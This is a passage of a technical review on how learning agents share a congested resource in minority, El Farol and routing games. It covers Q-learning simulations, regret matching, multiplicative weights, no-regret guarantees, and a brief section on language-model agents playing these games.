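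Neither rule explains how information affected sorting. Stochastic fictitious play uses only the number of entrants, so it predicts the same sorting under aggregate and full information, but full information produced much more. Players with aggregate information also sorted less than players who saw only their own payoffs. With three groups per condition, some of these differences could be due to chance.

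One explanation is that players try to build a reputation for entering. In the group that sorted first, three people competed for two places. In rounds 31 to 40 their average payoff fell to $6.20, which was $1.80 a round less than they would have earned by staying out, while a place would later pay only $0.20 more than staying out. One of them then gave up, and the group stayed sorted for 46 rounds. Such a contest makes more sense when players can see who keeps entering, but Duffy and Hopkins found no other clear case.

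The game also favoured sorting, because regular entrants earned only $0.20 more than the others. The gap is much larger in the minority game. Bottazzi, Devetag and Dosi (2001), in *Adaptive Learning and Emergent Coordination in Minority Games*, use a version that pays 1 to the minority and nothing to the majority. They argue that this inequality probably prevents players from repeating an outcome that worked once. Nobody on the losing side would gain by moving alone, but people who earn nothing round after round may be less willing to accept their position than those who earn $8.00 instead of $8.20.

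### Traders who split and still randomise

A population can also split when it is so large that each agent's own impact is negligible. In *Dynamical selection of Nash equilibria using reinforcement learning*, Nicole and Sollich (2018) studied traders who choose between two markets. A trader earns nothing in a round without a trading partner, so a buyer does better in a market with fewer buyers and more sellers. Traders learn only what happened in the market they used. Their score for that market moves towards the latest payoff, and their score for the other fades towards zero.

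This fading is enough to create habits. Suppose both markets pay 1 on average, and a trader uses the first with probability p. The scores then settle around p and 1 − p, so the market the trader uses more scores higher even though the two are equally good. Under the logit rule, an even split between the markets becomes unstable when Γ exceeds 2. At Γ = 3, the trader ends up using one of them 93% of the time. An ordinary Q-learner doesn't develop a preference this way because it leaves the estimate for the unused market unchanged.

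Nicole and Sollich simulated 20,000 traders for 50,000 rounds. Half bought with probability 0.2 and sold otherwise, and the other half bought with probability 0.8. The two markets set prices by mirror-image formulas. When Γ was low, traders of the same type had similar preferences. When Γ was above a threshold, they could split into two groups, each preferring a different market.

They also asked whether the split survives when agents learn almost perfectly. With infinitely many traders, payoffs depend only on the ratio of buyers to sellers in each market, so there are many Nash equilibria, as in the two-road game. Learning leads to these equilibria when Γ is large, memory is long and the score of the unused market hardly fades.

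Which equilibrium the traders reach depends on how the three conditions approach their limits. In one type of equilibrium, all traders of the same kind randomise in the same way, and in another, each trader always uses the same market. Nicole and Sollich also found a third type, in which groups of traders behave differently but at least one group still randomises. Traders can therefore split into groups without anyone becoming a pure regular or abstainer. Similarly, in *Convergence properties of the El Farol bar problem with social learning*, a population whose members learn from one another divides into "regulars" and "casuals".

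### Language-model agents

Recent experiments with language models have found lasting differences between agents, but little of the coordination that makes sorting useful. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had 11 agents play the minority game for 100 rounds and analysed the last 50. Eleven copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a volatility σ²/N of 1.00, the same as coin-tossers, while 11 copies of the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2.59. A sorted group would have had 0.09. The Pro agents' choices were positively correlated, so they tended to crowd onto the same side. There were only two or three runs of each kind. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* covers 43 El Farol runs of 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four agents each. Its 154 agents fell into three groups, which asked for the resource in about 85%, 59% and 20% of rounds. These habits partly reflected the personalities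 written into the agents' prompts, and 73% of the agents told to be optimistic joined the group that asked most often. The groups didn't fit the capacity. With four agents and two places, larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, while coin-tossing would have done so in 31%.

In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave 20 copies of GPT-4o the same prompt, with no assigned personalities. The agents moved around a grid with a bar in the middle and could talk to nearby agents. In ten runs of 1,000 steps, attendance usually settled slightly above the comfortable limit of 12. In one run, some agents stayed outside until the end, and another repeatedly left the crowded bar to make room. Identical models can therefore develop different habits, but these agents could talk to one another,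 unlike players in the minority game.

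## Simulated populations of Q-learners

The theorems on sorting don't cover Q-learners that keep a fixed step size, never stop exploring, and let their choices depend on past outcomes. Nobody has solved the minority game for a large population of such agents, so researchers' knowledge of it comes from simulations.

Most of the simulated games have binary payoffs, which depend only on whether an agent wins, as in Challet and Zhang's original version. Several papers measure the variance of attendance, and multiplying their figures by four gives σ²/N.

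### Early simulations

In *Q learning in the minority game* (2001), Andrecut and Ali replaced the game's standard learning rule with Q-learning. In their simulations, this suppressed the herding seen in the standard game, which they call the "crowd effect", and the population settled close to the best Nash equilibrium, where agents split almost evenly between the two options.

Catteeuw and Manderick (2009), in *Learning in the time-dependent minority game*, studied a version of the game in which capacity changes over time. In *Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents in Minority Games* (2011), they examined whether agents benefit from different learning parameters, using an evolutionary algorithm to adjust them. This gave good results for both the group and individual agents. The average of the evolved parameters was mostly a reasonable choice for a uniform population too, so the benefit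 may have come from the differences between agents rather than from a better average. A later version, *Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents in the Minority Game* (2012), reports that the population can waste less of the resource when its members use different parameters.

Catteeuw and Manderick also found that a learning rule can do well when everyone uses it but lose when it competes directly with other rules. Most simulations give all agents the same rule, so they can't show whether an agent would do better by using a different one.

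### Agents that remember only their own last choice

*Artificial intelligence meets minority game* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2018) simulates 5,001 agents choosing between two resources, each with room for half of them. An agent's state is its own last choice, so it needs only four estimates, one for staying with and one for switching from each resource. The reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The step size is κ = 0.9, so each estimate mostly reflects the latest experience. The discount factor is 0.9, and agents choose at random with probability ε = 0.02.

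Attendance at each resource swung above and below capacity. The swings shrank, then suddenly became large again, and the cycle repeated. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Q-learning eliminates herding and drives the population towards the best possible split. They show how attendance changes over time but don't report its volatility, so their result can't be compared directly with coin-tossing.

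Two kinds of agents emerged. Stayers always use the same resource and win every second round, so their estimate for staying alternates between about 4.8 and 5.2. Switchers change resource every round and, according to Zhang and colleagues, always win while the oscillation is regular, which would bring their estimates to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

In an ordinary minority game, however, most switchers would lose every round. Stayers don't move, so the crowded side can alternate only if most switchers are on it each time. A possible explanation is that, in the paper's equations for an average agent, the reward for moving to a resource depends on how crowded it was before the move. Agents then learn to go where there was room in the last round, which differs from learning to be in the minority. The shrinking swings are therefore weaker evidence about the standard game than they seem.

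The swings shrink because exploration turns switchers into stayers. Zhang and colleagues estimate that in each round a switcher becomes a stayer with a probability of about ε/2, or 1%, and a stayer becomes a switcher with a probability of about ε/16, or 0.1%. Without exploration, the numbers of switchers and stayers remain constant and the swings never shrink.

A burst begins when the same resource is overcrowded twice in a row, because its stayers lose both times and many of them start switching. Repeated overcrowding can occur when the stayers are unevenly divided between the resources, so that attendance oscillates around a value other than capacity. It can also occur by chance once the swings in attendance are as small as the random variation from exploration, which is about √(εN), or 10 agents. In an infinitely large population with evenly divided stayers, attendance would approach capacity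 without bursts.

### Agents that know last week's attendance

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal coordination of resources*, consider these fluctuations too large for a satisfactory solution. They suspect the cause is that the agents' states contain nothing about what other agents did. In their own model, 101 agents decide whether to go to a bar, and the state is the number who went last time. Each agent therefore keeps 204 estimates, all starting at zero. An agent receives a reward of 1 if it made the less common choice and 0 otherwise.

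The agents choose by softmax, with κ = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9. Their update differs slightly from standard Q-learning in using the average value of the next state under the agent's current choice probabilities instead of the value of its best option. Zheng and colleagues ran 100 simulations at each exploration level, discarded the first 50,000 rounds, and measured volatility over the next 5,000.

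| Intensity of choice Γ | Attendance | σ²/N |
|---|---|---|
| Above about 83 | Often repeats a fixed cycle | Falls from about 1 to 0.01 as Γ decreases towards 83 |
| About 4.2 to 83 | 50 or 51 in every round | 0.01 |
| About 0.2 to 4.2 | Irregular | Rises above 1, then returns to 1 |
| Below about 0.2 | Almost random | About 1 |

In the second range, the 101 agents share the bar as well as possible. They reach this state fastest at Γ ≈ 29. At Γ = 10, one population needed only about 260 rounds to reach it.

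When Γ is very high, a single win is enough to make an agent repeat its choice whenever the same attendance comes up again. The agents then act almost deterministically, and attendance runs through a repeating cycle, such as one of six rounds. The cycle lasts only if every agent wins at least once in it, even if attendance is far from 50 in most rounds. If an agent never wins, its estimate falls by 10% with every use, until its two estimates are almost equal and it begins to choose at random. This breaks the cycle, and the population moves to another one, until it reaches a cycle that lasts. About 30% of the populations still reached the even split by chance.

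A little more exploration disrupts the cycles and leaves the even split as the only lasting state, in which 50 agents always go and 50 never do. The remaining agent loses every round, because whichever side it joins has 51 members. Its estimates for both options stay near zero, so it chooses at random. Its choice decides which group wins, so every other agent wins half the time. Zheng and colleagues found that chance alone determines which agent becomes the permanent loser. If another agent makes a mistake, the loser may win once, but the preference it gains soon fades.

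### Sharing that depends on wrong estimates

The even split at Γ = 10 probably depends on the agents underestimating the option they don't use. An agent that wins half the time has an estimate of about 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 for its usual choice. If it switched for one round, it would lose that round but could then return to its usual choice, so switching is really worth about 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. With correct estimates and Γ = 10, each of the 100 regulars would switch in about 0.7% of rounds, and at least one would switch in about half of all rounds. Attendance would often leave the range of 50 to 51, and the advantage of keeping to one side would shrink.

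In the simulation, attendance stayed at 50 or 51. This is probably because agents rarely tried the other option after the first few hundred rounds, so their estimate of its value stayed close to the initial zero. Goll and colleagues found the same kind of error in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it made agents cooperate for a very long time without being in equilibrium. In the bar game, the error keeps the population sorted into agents that attend and agents that stay away.

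It may also explain why the discount factor matters so much. Zheng and colleagues varied κ and the discount factor at Γ = 10 and found the best sharing when κ was small and the discount factor large. When κ was large and the discount factor small, the agents did worse than coin-tossers. They attribute the better sharing to a small κ, which preserves experience, and a large discount factor, which gives agents better guidance from the future. But raising the discount factor from 0 to 0.9 also raises the estimate for the usual choice from 0.5 to 5, while the estimate for the neglected choice stays low. The agents then behave as if they were much more certain than their payoffs justify.

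Too much exploration breaks up the groups. At Γ ≈ 3.8, just below the best range, a population sorted itself after about 1,000 rounds but later fell apart. A few chance departures reduced other agents' winnings, which weakened their preferences and led to more departures. Since this population looked sorted for a long time, that range's lower limit of Γ ≈ 4.2 may depend on how long the simulations ran.

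At Γ = 2, the agents do worse than coin-tossers because some still have strong preferences, not because they herd. These strong preferences last about 100 times longer than the other agents' weak ones. The numbers of agents strongly preferring each side usually differ, which pushes attendance away from capacity for a long time. The other agents' random choices add to this slowly changing bias.

Zheng and colleagues got nearly the same ranges with 1,001 agents, with an even number of agents, and with capacities other than half the population.

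### Q-learners mixed with classical players

Sorting also helps when only some agents are Q-learners. In *Dual Reinforcement Learning Synergy in Resource Allocation*, 301 agents play a minority game that pays +1 to winners and −1 to losers. The classical players each hold two random strategy tables and always use the one with the higher score, which is the logit rule with infinite Γ. The Q-learners have κ = 0.1, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01. Both kinds of agent observe which resource won in each of the last three rounds, so there are P = 8 possible signals. Since α = P/N = 8/301 ≈ 0.03 is far below the critical value of 0.337, a population of only classical players would be in the region where fast learners can herd.

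A population of only Q-learners had lower volatility than one of coin-tossers. Replacing some Q-learners with classical players lowered volatility further, and it was lowest with about 73% classical players (roughly 220 of 301 agents). Just above that share, volatility jumped. Near the threshold, some simulations ended with low volatility and others with high volatility, with few in between. Physicists call such a change a first-order transition, and a statistical sign of it became stronger when the population grew from 301 to 501.

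The mixture works because the two groups' fluctuations partly cancel. If f_c and f_q are the two groups' shares of the population, and ψ_c and ψ_q are their volatilities per agent, the volatility of the whole population is

ψ = f_c ψ_c + f_q ψ_q + 2r √(f_c ψ_c · f_q ψ_q),

where r is the correlation between the numbers of agents from each group who choose a given resource. If f_c ψ_c and f_q ψ_q are both 0.5, the total is 1 when r = 0 and only 0.1 when r = −0.9. In the simulations, r was negative below the threshold, and the whole population was less volatile than either group.

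With few classical players, most Q-learners belonged to two groups of equal size that nearly always chose opposite resources. A third group changed their choices together and offset the fluctuations of the classical players. As the share of classical players rose, the two fixed groups shrank and the third grew until it made up most of the Q-learners. The analysis was set to sort the agents into three clusters, so the number three is not a finding, but the agents' estimates also fell into distinct groups, which supports the division.

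Agents in the third group learned a momentum strategy, choosing the resource that had won most recently, much as some traders buy rising shares and sell falling ones. After one resource had won three times in a row, these agents moved to it together and usually made it the crowded one. This made long winning streaks rarer than under random choice and improved the use of both resources. The agents who ended the streaks earned less than the Q-learners who stayed with one resource. In financial markets, momentum strategies have often earned higher returns, and the researchers attribute the difference to the lack of delay in their model.

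Almost all classical players were frozen below the threshold, meaning that they always used the same table, but few were frozen above it. In the exact solution for a population of logit learners, the frozen state that is easy to analyse exists only above the critical α. Here the classical players froze even though α was very low, probably because the Q-learners had removed most of the fluctuations that would have made classical players change tables. Once there were too few Q-learners to remove these fluctuations, the classical players kept changing tables and the cancellation failed.

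### Fast and slow learners on a transport network

Agents who learn at different speeds may also share a resource unequally. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, simulated 200 commuters travelling to the same destination, half from each of two starting points. Each commuter keeps one estimate per route, without states, and the reward is minus the travel cost, which rises with crowding. All commuters explore less over time. The researchers ran 40 simulations of 10,000 rounds for each setting.

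The average κ was 0.2, but the ratio between the two groups' values ranged from 5:1 to 1:5. At 5:1, κ is 0.33 for one group and 0.07 for the other. A fast learner must use a route about twice to correct half the error in its estimate, and a slow learner about ten times.

The first network is based on Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes traffic worse because everyone uses it. In equilibrium, a free link between two junctions raises the total travel cost from 300 to 400, and commuters from both places always have equal costs. When both groups learned equally fast, the total cost settled between these two values, and neither group had a lasting advantage. When one group learned faster, it had shorter trips throughout, and its advantage grew with the ratio of the learning speeds. The total cost was about the same as with equal learning speeds, so it did not reflect this inequality.

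The second network represents part of the Amsterdam metro before the North–South line opened, after it opened, and with a possible future line. Commuters travel to Centraal station from the west or the east of the city. When commuters are perfectly informed, each extension lowers both the total cost (from 9,700 to 7,349 and then 6,648) and the difference in average cost between west and east (from 27 to 13.75 and then 4.52).

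Learners did not always get these benefits. On the oldest network, total cost eventually reached the equilibrium value and the faster group's advantage faded. With the North–South line, total cost also reached the equilibrium value, but when eastern commuters learned faster, western commuters ended up with longer trips than in equilibrium. With the future line, total cost stayed above the minimum for some ratios even after learning had finished, and in several cases the slower group still had longer trips. Michailidis and colleagues explain that fast learners take advantage of new routes before others adapt. The advantage probably lasts because exploration declines, so slow learners stop trying alternatives before they have corrected their estimates.

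This may not contradict the finding of Zheng and colleagues that a small κ is best, because they gave all agents the same κ and measured how well the whole population shared the bar, while Michailidis and colleagues compared groups within one population. An agent might benefit from learning faster than the others even if the population does worse when everyone learns fast. That would fit Catteeuw and Manderick's result that rules which do well in uniform populations can lose in mixed ones, but neither of the newer studies tested this explanation.

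### How far the results extend

With suitable settings, Q-learners avoided or reduced the large swings of the standard game in all the minority-game simulations. Where researchers examined individual behaviour, the agents had developed lasting differences, and most of the improvement came from agents who kept to one side. The agents needed some exploration to reach this state.

The best results depend on tuned parameters. The range of Γ from 4.2 to 83 applies to payoffs of 0 and 1, κ = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9. Doubling the payoffs would double the estimates and halve both limits of the range. Agents in a real setting would not know in advance which Γ to use. The three studies that describe individual behaviour in the minority game all rely on a discount factor of 0.9, and the only one that varied it systematically found that low values can make agents perform worse than coin-tossers.

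With binary payoffs, the fall in volatility also overstates how much the agents gain. When 101 coin-tossers play for 1 or 0, each wins 46% of the time. In the sorted population, the average is 49.5%, because at most 50 agents can win each round. Volatility falls by a factor of 100, but the average payoff rises by less than a tenth. With linear payoffs, the average loss per agent would fall from 1 to 0.01.

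Population size also matters more with binary payoffs. An agent's own choice affects whether its side wins only if the others are split exactly evenly. If all agents choose by coin toss, this happens in 8% of rounds with 101 agents, 2.5% with 1,001 and 1.1% with 5,001. But in the linear game without signals, an agent's own impact is always one point. The effect that pushes slow, well-informed Q-learners to sort themselves therefore weakens as a binary game grows. Sorting still occurred in the successful run with 1,001 agents, perhaps because agents underestimate the options they neglect, but that run doesn't show what happens in the limit of infinitely many agents, where the exact solutions apply.

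These simulations show what happened for particular settings and running times, but they don't provide a formula for volatility or prove that a state lasts. Zhang and colleagues wrote equations for their model that reproduce the shrinking swings and bursts, but they assumed that all agents have identical estimates, and the equations still have to be solved numerically. Zheng and colleagues have no theory of their dynamics, and say that one obstacle is how hard it is to turn a table of estimates into a few continuous variables. Nobody has derived the 73% threshold in the mixed population, because every Q-learner has a different table and the methods that worked for simpler models don't apply.

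## Regret-based learning and its relation to logit learning

Regret-based rules give each agent a guarantee that holds whatever the other agents do, and the simulated Q-learners have no such guarantee. Some of these rules are equivalent to logit learning.

### External regret and swap regret

External regret compares an agent's earnings with those of the best single option. Suppose the agent earned ē per round on average, and would have earned ū_k by always choosing option k while the others' choices stayed the same. The regret for k is then ū_k − ē, and external regret is the largest of these regrets. A learning rule is "no-regret" if its external regret falls to zero or below in the long run, however the others behave.

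Swap regret compares the agent's earnings with what it would have earned by replacing one option with another every time it used it. Suppose a driver takes road A on half of all days and road B on the other half, and both roads always take 10 minutes. Road C would have taken 8 minutes on the A days and 12 on the B days. Always taking C would have averaged 10 minutes, so the driver has no external regret. Replacing A with C would have saved two minutes on half the days, so the swap regret averages one minute a day.

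With only two options, an agent without external regret has no swap regret either. The regret for not always going to the bar comes entirely from the weeks when the agent stayed at home, because in the other weeks it went anyway. It therefore equals the gain from replacing every "stay" with "go".

### Regret matching step by step

Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, in which an agent chooses options in proportion to their positive regrets, is a no-regret rule. Only the proportions matter, so the agent can keep running totals instead of averages. After each round, it adds to each option's total the payoff that option would have given, minus the payoff the agent received.

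Regret matching has no parameter Γ. If all payoffs become 100 times larger, so do all the regrets, and the probabilities stay the same. A logit learner would react as if Γ had risen a hundredfold. Dividing payoffs by N likewise does not affect regret matching, but it moves the herding threshold of logit learners from 2/N to 2.

To see why the regrets shrink, suppose the totals are 3 for going and 1 for staying at home, so the agent goes with probability 3/4. If going has a payoff of 1 and staying has a payoff of −1 in the next round, the agent's expected payoff is 0.5. The total for going rises by 0.5 and the total for staying falls by 1.5. These changes cancel when weighted by the totals, because 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 1.5 = 0. They cancel for any payoffs, since the probabilities are proportional to the totals.

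The sum of the squared positive totals can therefore grow only through the squares of the changes, which add at most a fixed amount per round on average. After T rounds, each total is at most of order √T, so the average regret is at most of order 1/√T. This argument applies a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1956. No rule can guarantee a faster decline, because chance alone produces regrets of this size when the other agents randomise with fixed probabilities.

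Hart and Mas-Colell's main procedure uses swap regret instead. The agent switches from its last choice to another option with a probability equal to the swap regret for that change, divided by a constant μ. This constant is large enough that the agent always has some chance of repeating its last choice.

The chance of staying despite regret is essential. Two drivers who want to avoid each other but start on the same road would move together forever if both switched whenever they had any regret. Because each sometimes stays, one eventually moves alone. Hart and Mas-Colell make the same point with two agents who want to match each other.

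### Softmax over regrets is a logit rule

Now suppose the agent applies softmax to its average regrets instead of cutting off the negative ones. The weight of option k is

exp(Γ(ū_k − ē)) = exp(Γū_k) × exp(−Γē).

Subtracting the agent's own earnings has no effect on its choices, because the resulting factor exp(−Γē) is the same for every option and cancels when the agent divides by the sum of the weights. The agent therefore chooses by softmax over the average payoffs that the options would have earned, which is smooth fictitious play.

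The same cancellation works with totals instead of averages and gives logit learning without forgetting, also called multiplicative weights. In this rule, Bielawski and colleagues multiply an option's weight by (1 − ε) raised to the power of its cost. With ε = 0.1, which corresponds to Γ = −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105, a cost of 1 lowers the weight by 10%.

The exact solution of the minority game therefore already describes one kind of regret-based learner, since agents in the game use multiplicative weights over their strategy tables. However, naive agents misjudge their regrets because they ignore their own impact on the outcome.

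In *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) call softmax over average regrets "smooth regret matching". They study large populations whose members play two-agent games with members of neighbouring populations. In the long run, the learning follows the equation for smooth Q-learning. Learning slows as the averages cover more rounds, but it proceeds at a constant rate if time is measured as the logarithm of the number of rounds. In weighted potential games, the agents converge to logit equilibria, and differences in their initial regrets disappear.

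Regret matching with positive parts is a different rule because the agent's earnings determine which regrets are positive. Suppose always going would have earned an average of −0.4 and always staying home −0.8. The table compares the two rules for three levels of actual earnings.

| Agent's average earnings | Regret for going | Regret for staying | Chance of going, softmax with Γ = 3 | Chance of going, regret matching |
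|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 77% | 75% |
| −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 77% | 100% |
| −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 77% | Not defined by the rule |

In the second row, regret matching gives staying at home zero probability because its regret is negative. It would do the same if the two regrets were 0.001 and −0.001, and it would choose staying with certainty if the signs were reversed. Softmax would pick each option about half the time in both cases. Regret matching cuts off negative regrets, so the rule has a kink at zero, and near that point a tiny change in payoffs can reverse an agent's behaviour.

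In the third row, no regret is positive, and Hart and Mas-Colell allow any choice. An agent that repeats its last choice, as in their main procedure, keeps it until some regret becomes positive again, whereas a softmax agent with fixed Γ never stops trying both options.

Continued exploration leaves an agent with some regret. If one option's payoff is always g higher than the other's, an agent who uses softmax over averages keeps a regret of g/(1 + exp(Γg)), which is at most about 0.28/Γ, or 0.028 at Γ = 10. According to Hart and Mas-Colell, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved in 1995 that smooth fictitious play can make the remaining regret as small as desired if the agent explores little enough, whatever the other agents do.

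### Regret in a group of five

Whether agents using regret matching stop switching in the minority game depends on how they calculate their regrets. In a group of five, for example, three agents might choose +1 and two −1. The true regret, which accounts for how an agent's own switch would change the total, is then 0 for the majority agents and −4 for the minority agents. No agent has a positive regret, so if agents without positive regret repeat their choices, every agent's choice is fixed from the first round.

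A naive agent in the majority sees that the other side earned +1 and calculates a gain of 2 from switching. All three majority agents then join the other two on −1, and everyone earns −5. In the third round, the three who moved choose +1 with probability 5/6 and the other two choose it with certainty, so the chance that all five choose the same side again is 58%.

In a 4–1 split, a majority agent's true regret is 4, while a naive agent calculates 6. In general, majority agents have a true regret of 2|A| − 2 and a naive regret of 2|A|.

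Even agents who calculate correctly can overshoot from this position. All four majority agents switch, because −1 is the only option with a positive regret, and the split becomes 5–0. The four now have total regrets of 8 for +1 and 4 for −1, so each returns to +1 with probability 2/3, while the fifth agent has no regret and stays. The probability of a 3–2 split is then 69%. The four don't stop switching at once, because they still have regrets from the first two rounds.

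Naive agents have no reason to settle on any split between the two sides. If every agent chooses a side by coin toss, each earns −1 per round on average but believes it would have earned 0 on either side. Both regrets are then 1, so the agent keeps choosing by coin toss. Naive logit learners also stay in this state when they learn slowly.

### What no regret guarantees

If every agent uses a no-regret rule, the distribution of past joint choices approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are probability distributions over joint choices in which no agent would gain on average by committing to one option in advance. If swap regrets vanish too, the distribution of past choices approaches the smaller set of correlated equilibria, in which an agent can't gain by deviating even after learning which option the draw assigned to it. *Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games*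 (2016) lists both results. Every Nash equilibrium belongs to both sets.

In the linear minority game, this guarantee limits volatility. Let M̄ be the average sum of the other agents' choices. An agent who always plays +1 earns −1 − M̄ on average, and one who always plays −1 earns −1 + M̄. At least one of these is −1 or more, so an agent without regret loses at most one point per round on average. The agents together lose A² per round, so if they all measure their regrets correctly and eliminate them, σ²/N can't exceed 1 in the long run, which is its value when agents choose by coin toss.

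Regret-based learners may do no better than coin-tossing, because both coin-tossing and a sorted population, where σ²/N is 1/N, leave no regret.

Agents can have no regret even if play never settles. Suppose five agents always split 3–2 but take turns being in the minority, and that the smaller side is +1 as often as −1. Each agent wins in two rounds out of five and earns −0.2 on average. Always playing the same side would have earned −1, so nobody has any regret.

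Naive agents can't all eliminate the regrets they calculate. They believe that the better of the two sides would have paid at least 0 on average, while the group's actual payoffs add up to −A² in every round.

In other congestion games the guarantee can be much weaker. Panageas, Skoulakis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games* that coarse correlated equilibria can include choices that are worse than some alternative no matter what the other players do.

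### Traffic without regret

The guarantee is stronger when each agent is a negligible part of the traffic. Take the two roads with costs 2x and 3(1 − x), which balance when a share x = 60% of drivers take the first. Weighting the two costs by 0.6 and 0.4 always gives 1.2, however the traffic divides. One of the roads therefore costs at most 1.2 on average over any period. The average driver pays

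2x² + 3(1 − x)² = 1.2 + 5(x − 0.6)².

The average regret is thus at least five times the mean of (x − 0.6)². If it is below 0.05, x is typically within ten percentage points of the equilibrium. Drivers without regret must be close to equilibrium on most days, not just on average.

Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010), in *Routing Without Regret*, proved that in networks with infinitely many drivers, most drivers are on a nearly fastest route on most days. The drivers may use different rules and need not know one another's, as long as each rule leaves no regret. The theorem doesn't cover every driver on every day, because a no-regret rule may occasionally try a bad route, and must do so if drivers see only their own travel times.

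If costs rise linearly with traffic, the total cost is at most a third above the lowest possible total, plus a term that goes to zero as the regret does. The proven speed of convergence is low. For parallel roads, the bound on the number of days grows as the inverse eighth power of the tolerated error, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 256.

A fixed learning rate can prevent this convergence. *The route to chaos in routing games* calculates the regret of drivers who use multiplicative weights to choose between two roads. Their average regret approaches the total demand times the mean squared distance of x from the balance, so it stays positive if the traffic keeps oscillating or is chaotic. If the share on one of two identical roads alternates between 93% and 7%, as it does for logit learners with Γ = 3, drivers' average travel times are 74% longer than they would be if they always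 took the same road. Multiplicative weights is a no-regret rule in the strict sense only if Γ shrinks over time.

Blum and colleagues also show that their bound has to depend on how steeply costs rise. In their example, one road is free as long as no more than a third of all drivers use it, and the other as long as no more than two thirds do. Above its limit, a road's cost jumps to 1 for everyone on it. If the drivers split exactly one third to two thirds, they all travel free. But drivers without regret can also alternately overload the two roads, so that each road costs 1 on about half the days. Whenever a road is overloaded, at least a third of the drivers incur a cost of 1, although they could have travelled free on the other road.

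The El Farol bar game has such a jump, for example in *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026). Suppose again that going pays 1 if attendance is below 60% and −1 otherwise, that staying at home pays nothing, and that the population is infinitely large. An argument like the one for the two roads shows that the average distance between attendance and 60% can't exceed the average regret, so agents without regret keep attendance almost exactly at capacity.

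Regret-based learners still earn close to zero on average, because the bar is crowded in about half of the weeks. If it were pleasant in more than half, the people who stayed at home would regret it, and if it were crowded in more than half, the people who went would regret going. A sorted group of 100 people, in which the same 60 go every week and earn 1 each, would also have no regret.

Blum and colleagues studied a limited case with finitely many drivers and several parallel roads, where the delay on each road equals its load. Each driver who uses a good no-regret rule has an expected delay at most slightly above what it would be if everyone picked a road at random. As in the minority game, the rule is not guaranteed to do better than random choice.

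### Multiplicative weights and other no-regret rules

Multiplicative weights can do better than the general no-regret guarantee. *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games* (Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos, 2009) proves that this learning rule leads to pure Nash equilibria in almost all congestion games with finitely many agents.

In the remaining games, play approaches a set of equilibria that Kleinberg and colleagues call weakly stable. In these equilibria, if one randomising agent commits to any option it was using, the other randomising agents remain indifferent between theirs.

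The minority game with an odd number of agents is one of the exceptions, since one agent can be indifferent between the two sides. Coin-tossing isn't weakly stable there, because if one of five coin-tossers commits to +1, the other four earn more by playing −1. The only weakly stable equilibria have (N − 1)/2 agents fixed on each side, while the last agent can play either side or mix. The theorem thus favours sorting for slow learners who account for their own impact, as Duffy and Hopkins found for entry games.

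Under multiplicative weights, an agent that chooses a side with probability p changes p in proportion to p(1 − p) times the payoff difference between the sides, always towards the side that pays more. When agents learn slowly, each such change raises the game's potential, and states in which several agents randomise are not maxima of the potential. The no-regret rules in Blum and colleagues' theorem only have to keep long-run average earnings high, so agents using them can cycle or take turns.

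### Learners who see only their own payoff

Drivers usually don't see forgone payoffs, so they have to estimate their regrets. Since 2022, researchers have studied whether agents who see only their own payoffs can learn to play an equilibrium in a reasonable number of rounds. This is difficult in road networks because the number of routes can grow exponentially with the number of road segments.

Cui, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Congestion Games with Bandit Feedback*, gave the first rule that lets independent agents learn in a time that doesn't depend on the number of routes. They measure progress by Nash regret, which is the sum over rounds of the largest gain that any agent could have made by changing its strategy in that round. If the average Nash regret goes to zero, play must come close to an equilibrium at some point. But the rule doesn't protect an individual agent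 if the others don't follow it, so a selfish agent has no particular reason to adopt it.

Panageas and colleagues found a rule that does both. Each agent keeps a probability for every road segment and learns the delays on the segments it used. It estimates the delay on each of those segments by dividing the observed delay by its probability of using the segment, and it sets the estimate for every other segment to zero. These estimates are correct on average. The agent then shifts its probabilities slightly away from slow segments and converts them into probabilities for a small number of complete routes.

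The agent also keeps every useful segment's probability above a minimum, because very small probabilities would make the estimates too noisy. For example, an agent that uses a segment with probability 0.001 and meets a ten-minute delay records it as 10,000 minutes.

*Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Dadi, Panageas and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to agents who learn only the total time of their trip. In both papers, the average regret falls at least as fast as T^(−1/5), so halving the bound takes 32 times as many rounds, compared with four times for regret matching with full information. The bound on the time to reach an approximate equilibrium grows with the number of agents, n, as n^6.5 when agents see segment delays and as n^13.5 when they see only the total. For 100 agents, these factors are 10¹³ and 10²⁷. These are upper bounds, so actual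 learning may be much faster, but the theorems don't guarantee convergence within any realistic time.

Convergence here means that the agents' strategies are close to equilibrium in almost all rounds, though they may keep changing. *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (2026) studies games where all agents have the same options and addresses the harder question of whether the final strategies are in equilibrium.

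The theorems also allow mixed equilibria. In the minority game, they are consistent with both coin-tossing and sorting, and so with any volatility between 1 and N. The sorting results for multiplicative weights and for reinforcement learning are more informative about how well agents share the resource.

### Tests in the minority game and El Farol

Few studies, if any, have tested regret matching with positive parts in the minority game or in El Farol. The closest evidence comes from two rules equivalent to softmax over correctly measured regrets. Under the first, the logit learning of Marsili and colleagues with η = 1, each agent settles on one strategy table. The second, Duffy and Hopkins's version of stochastic fictitious play, leads to sorting when Γ is large.

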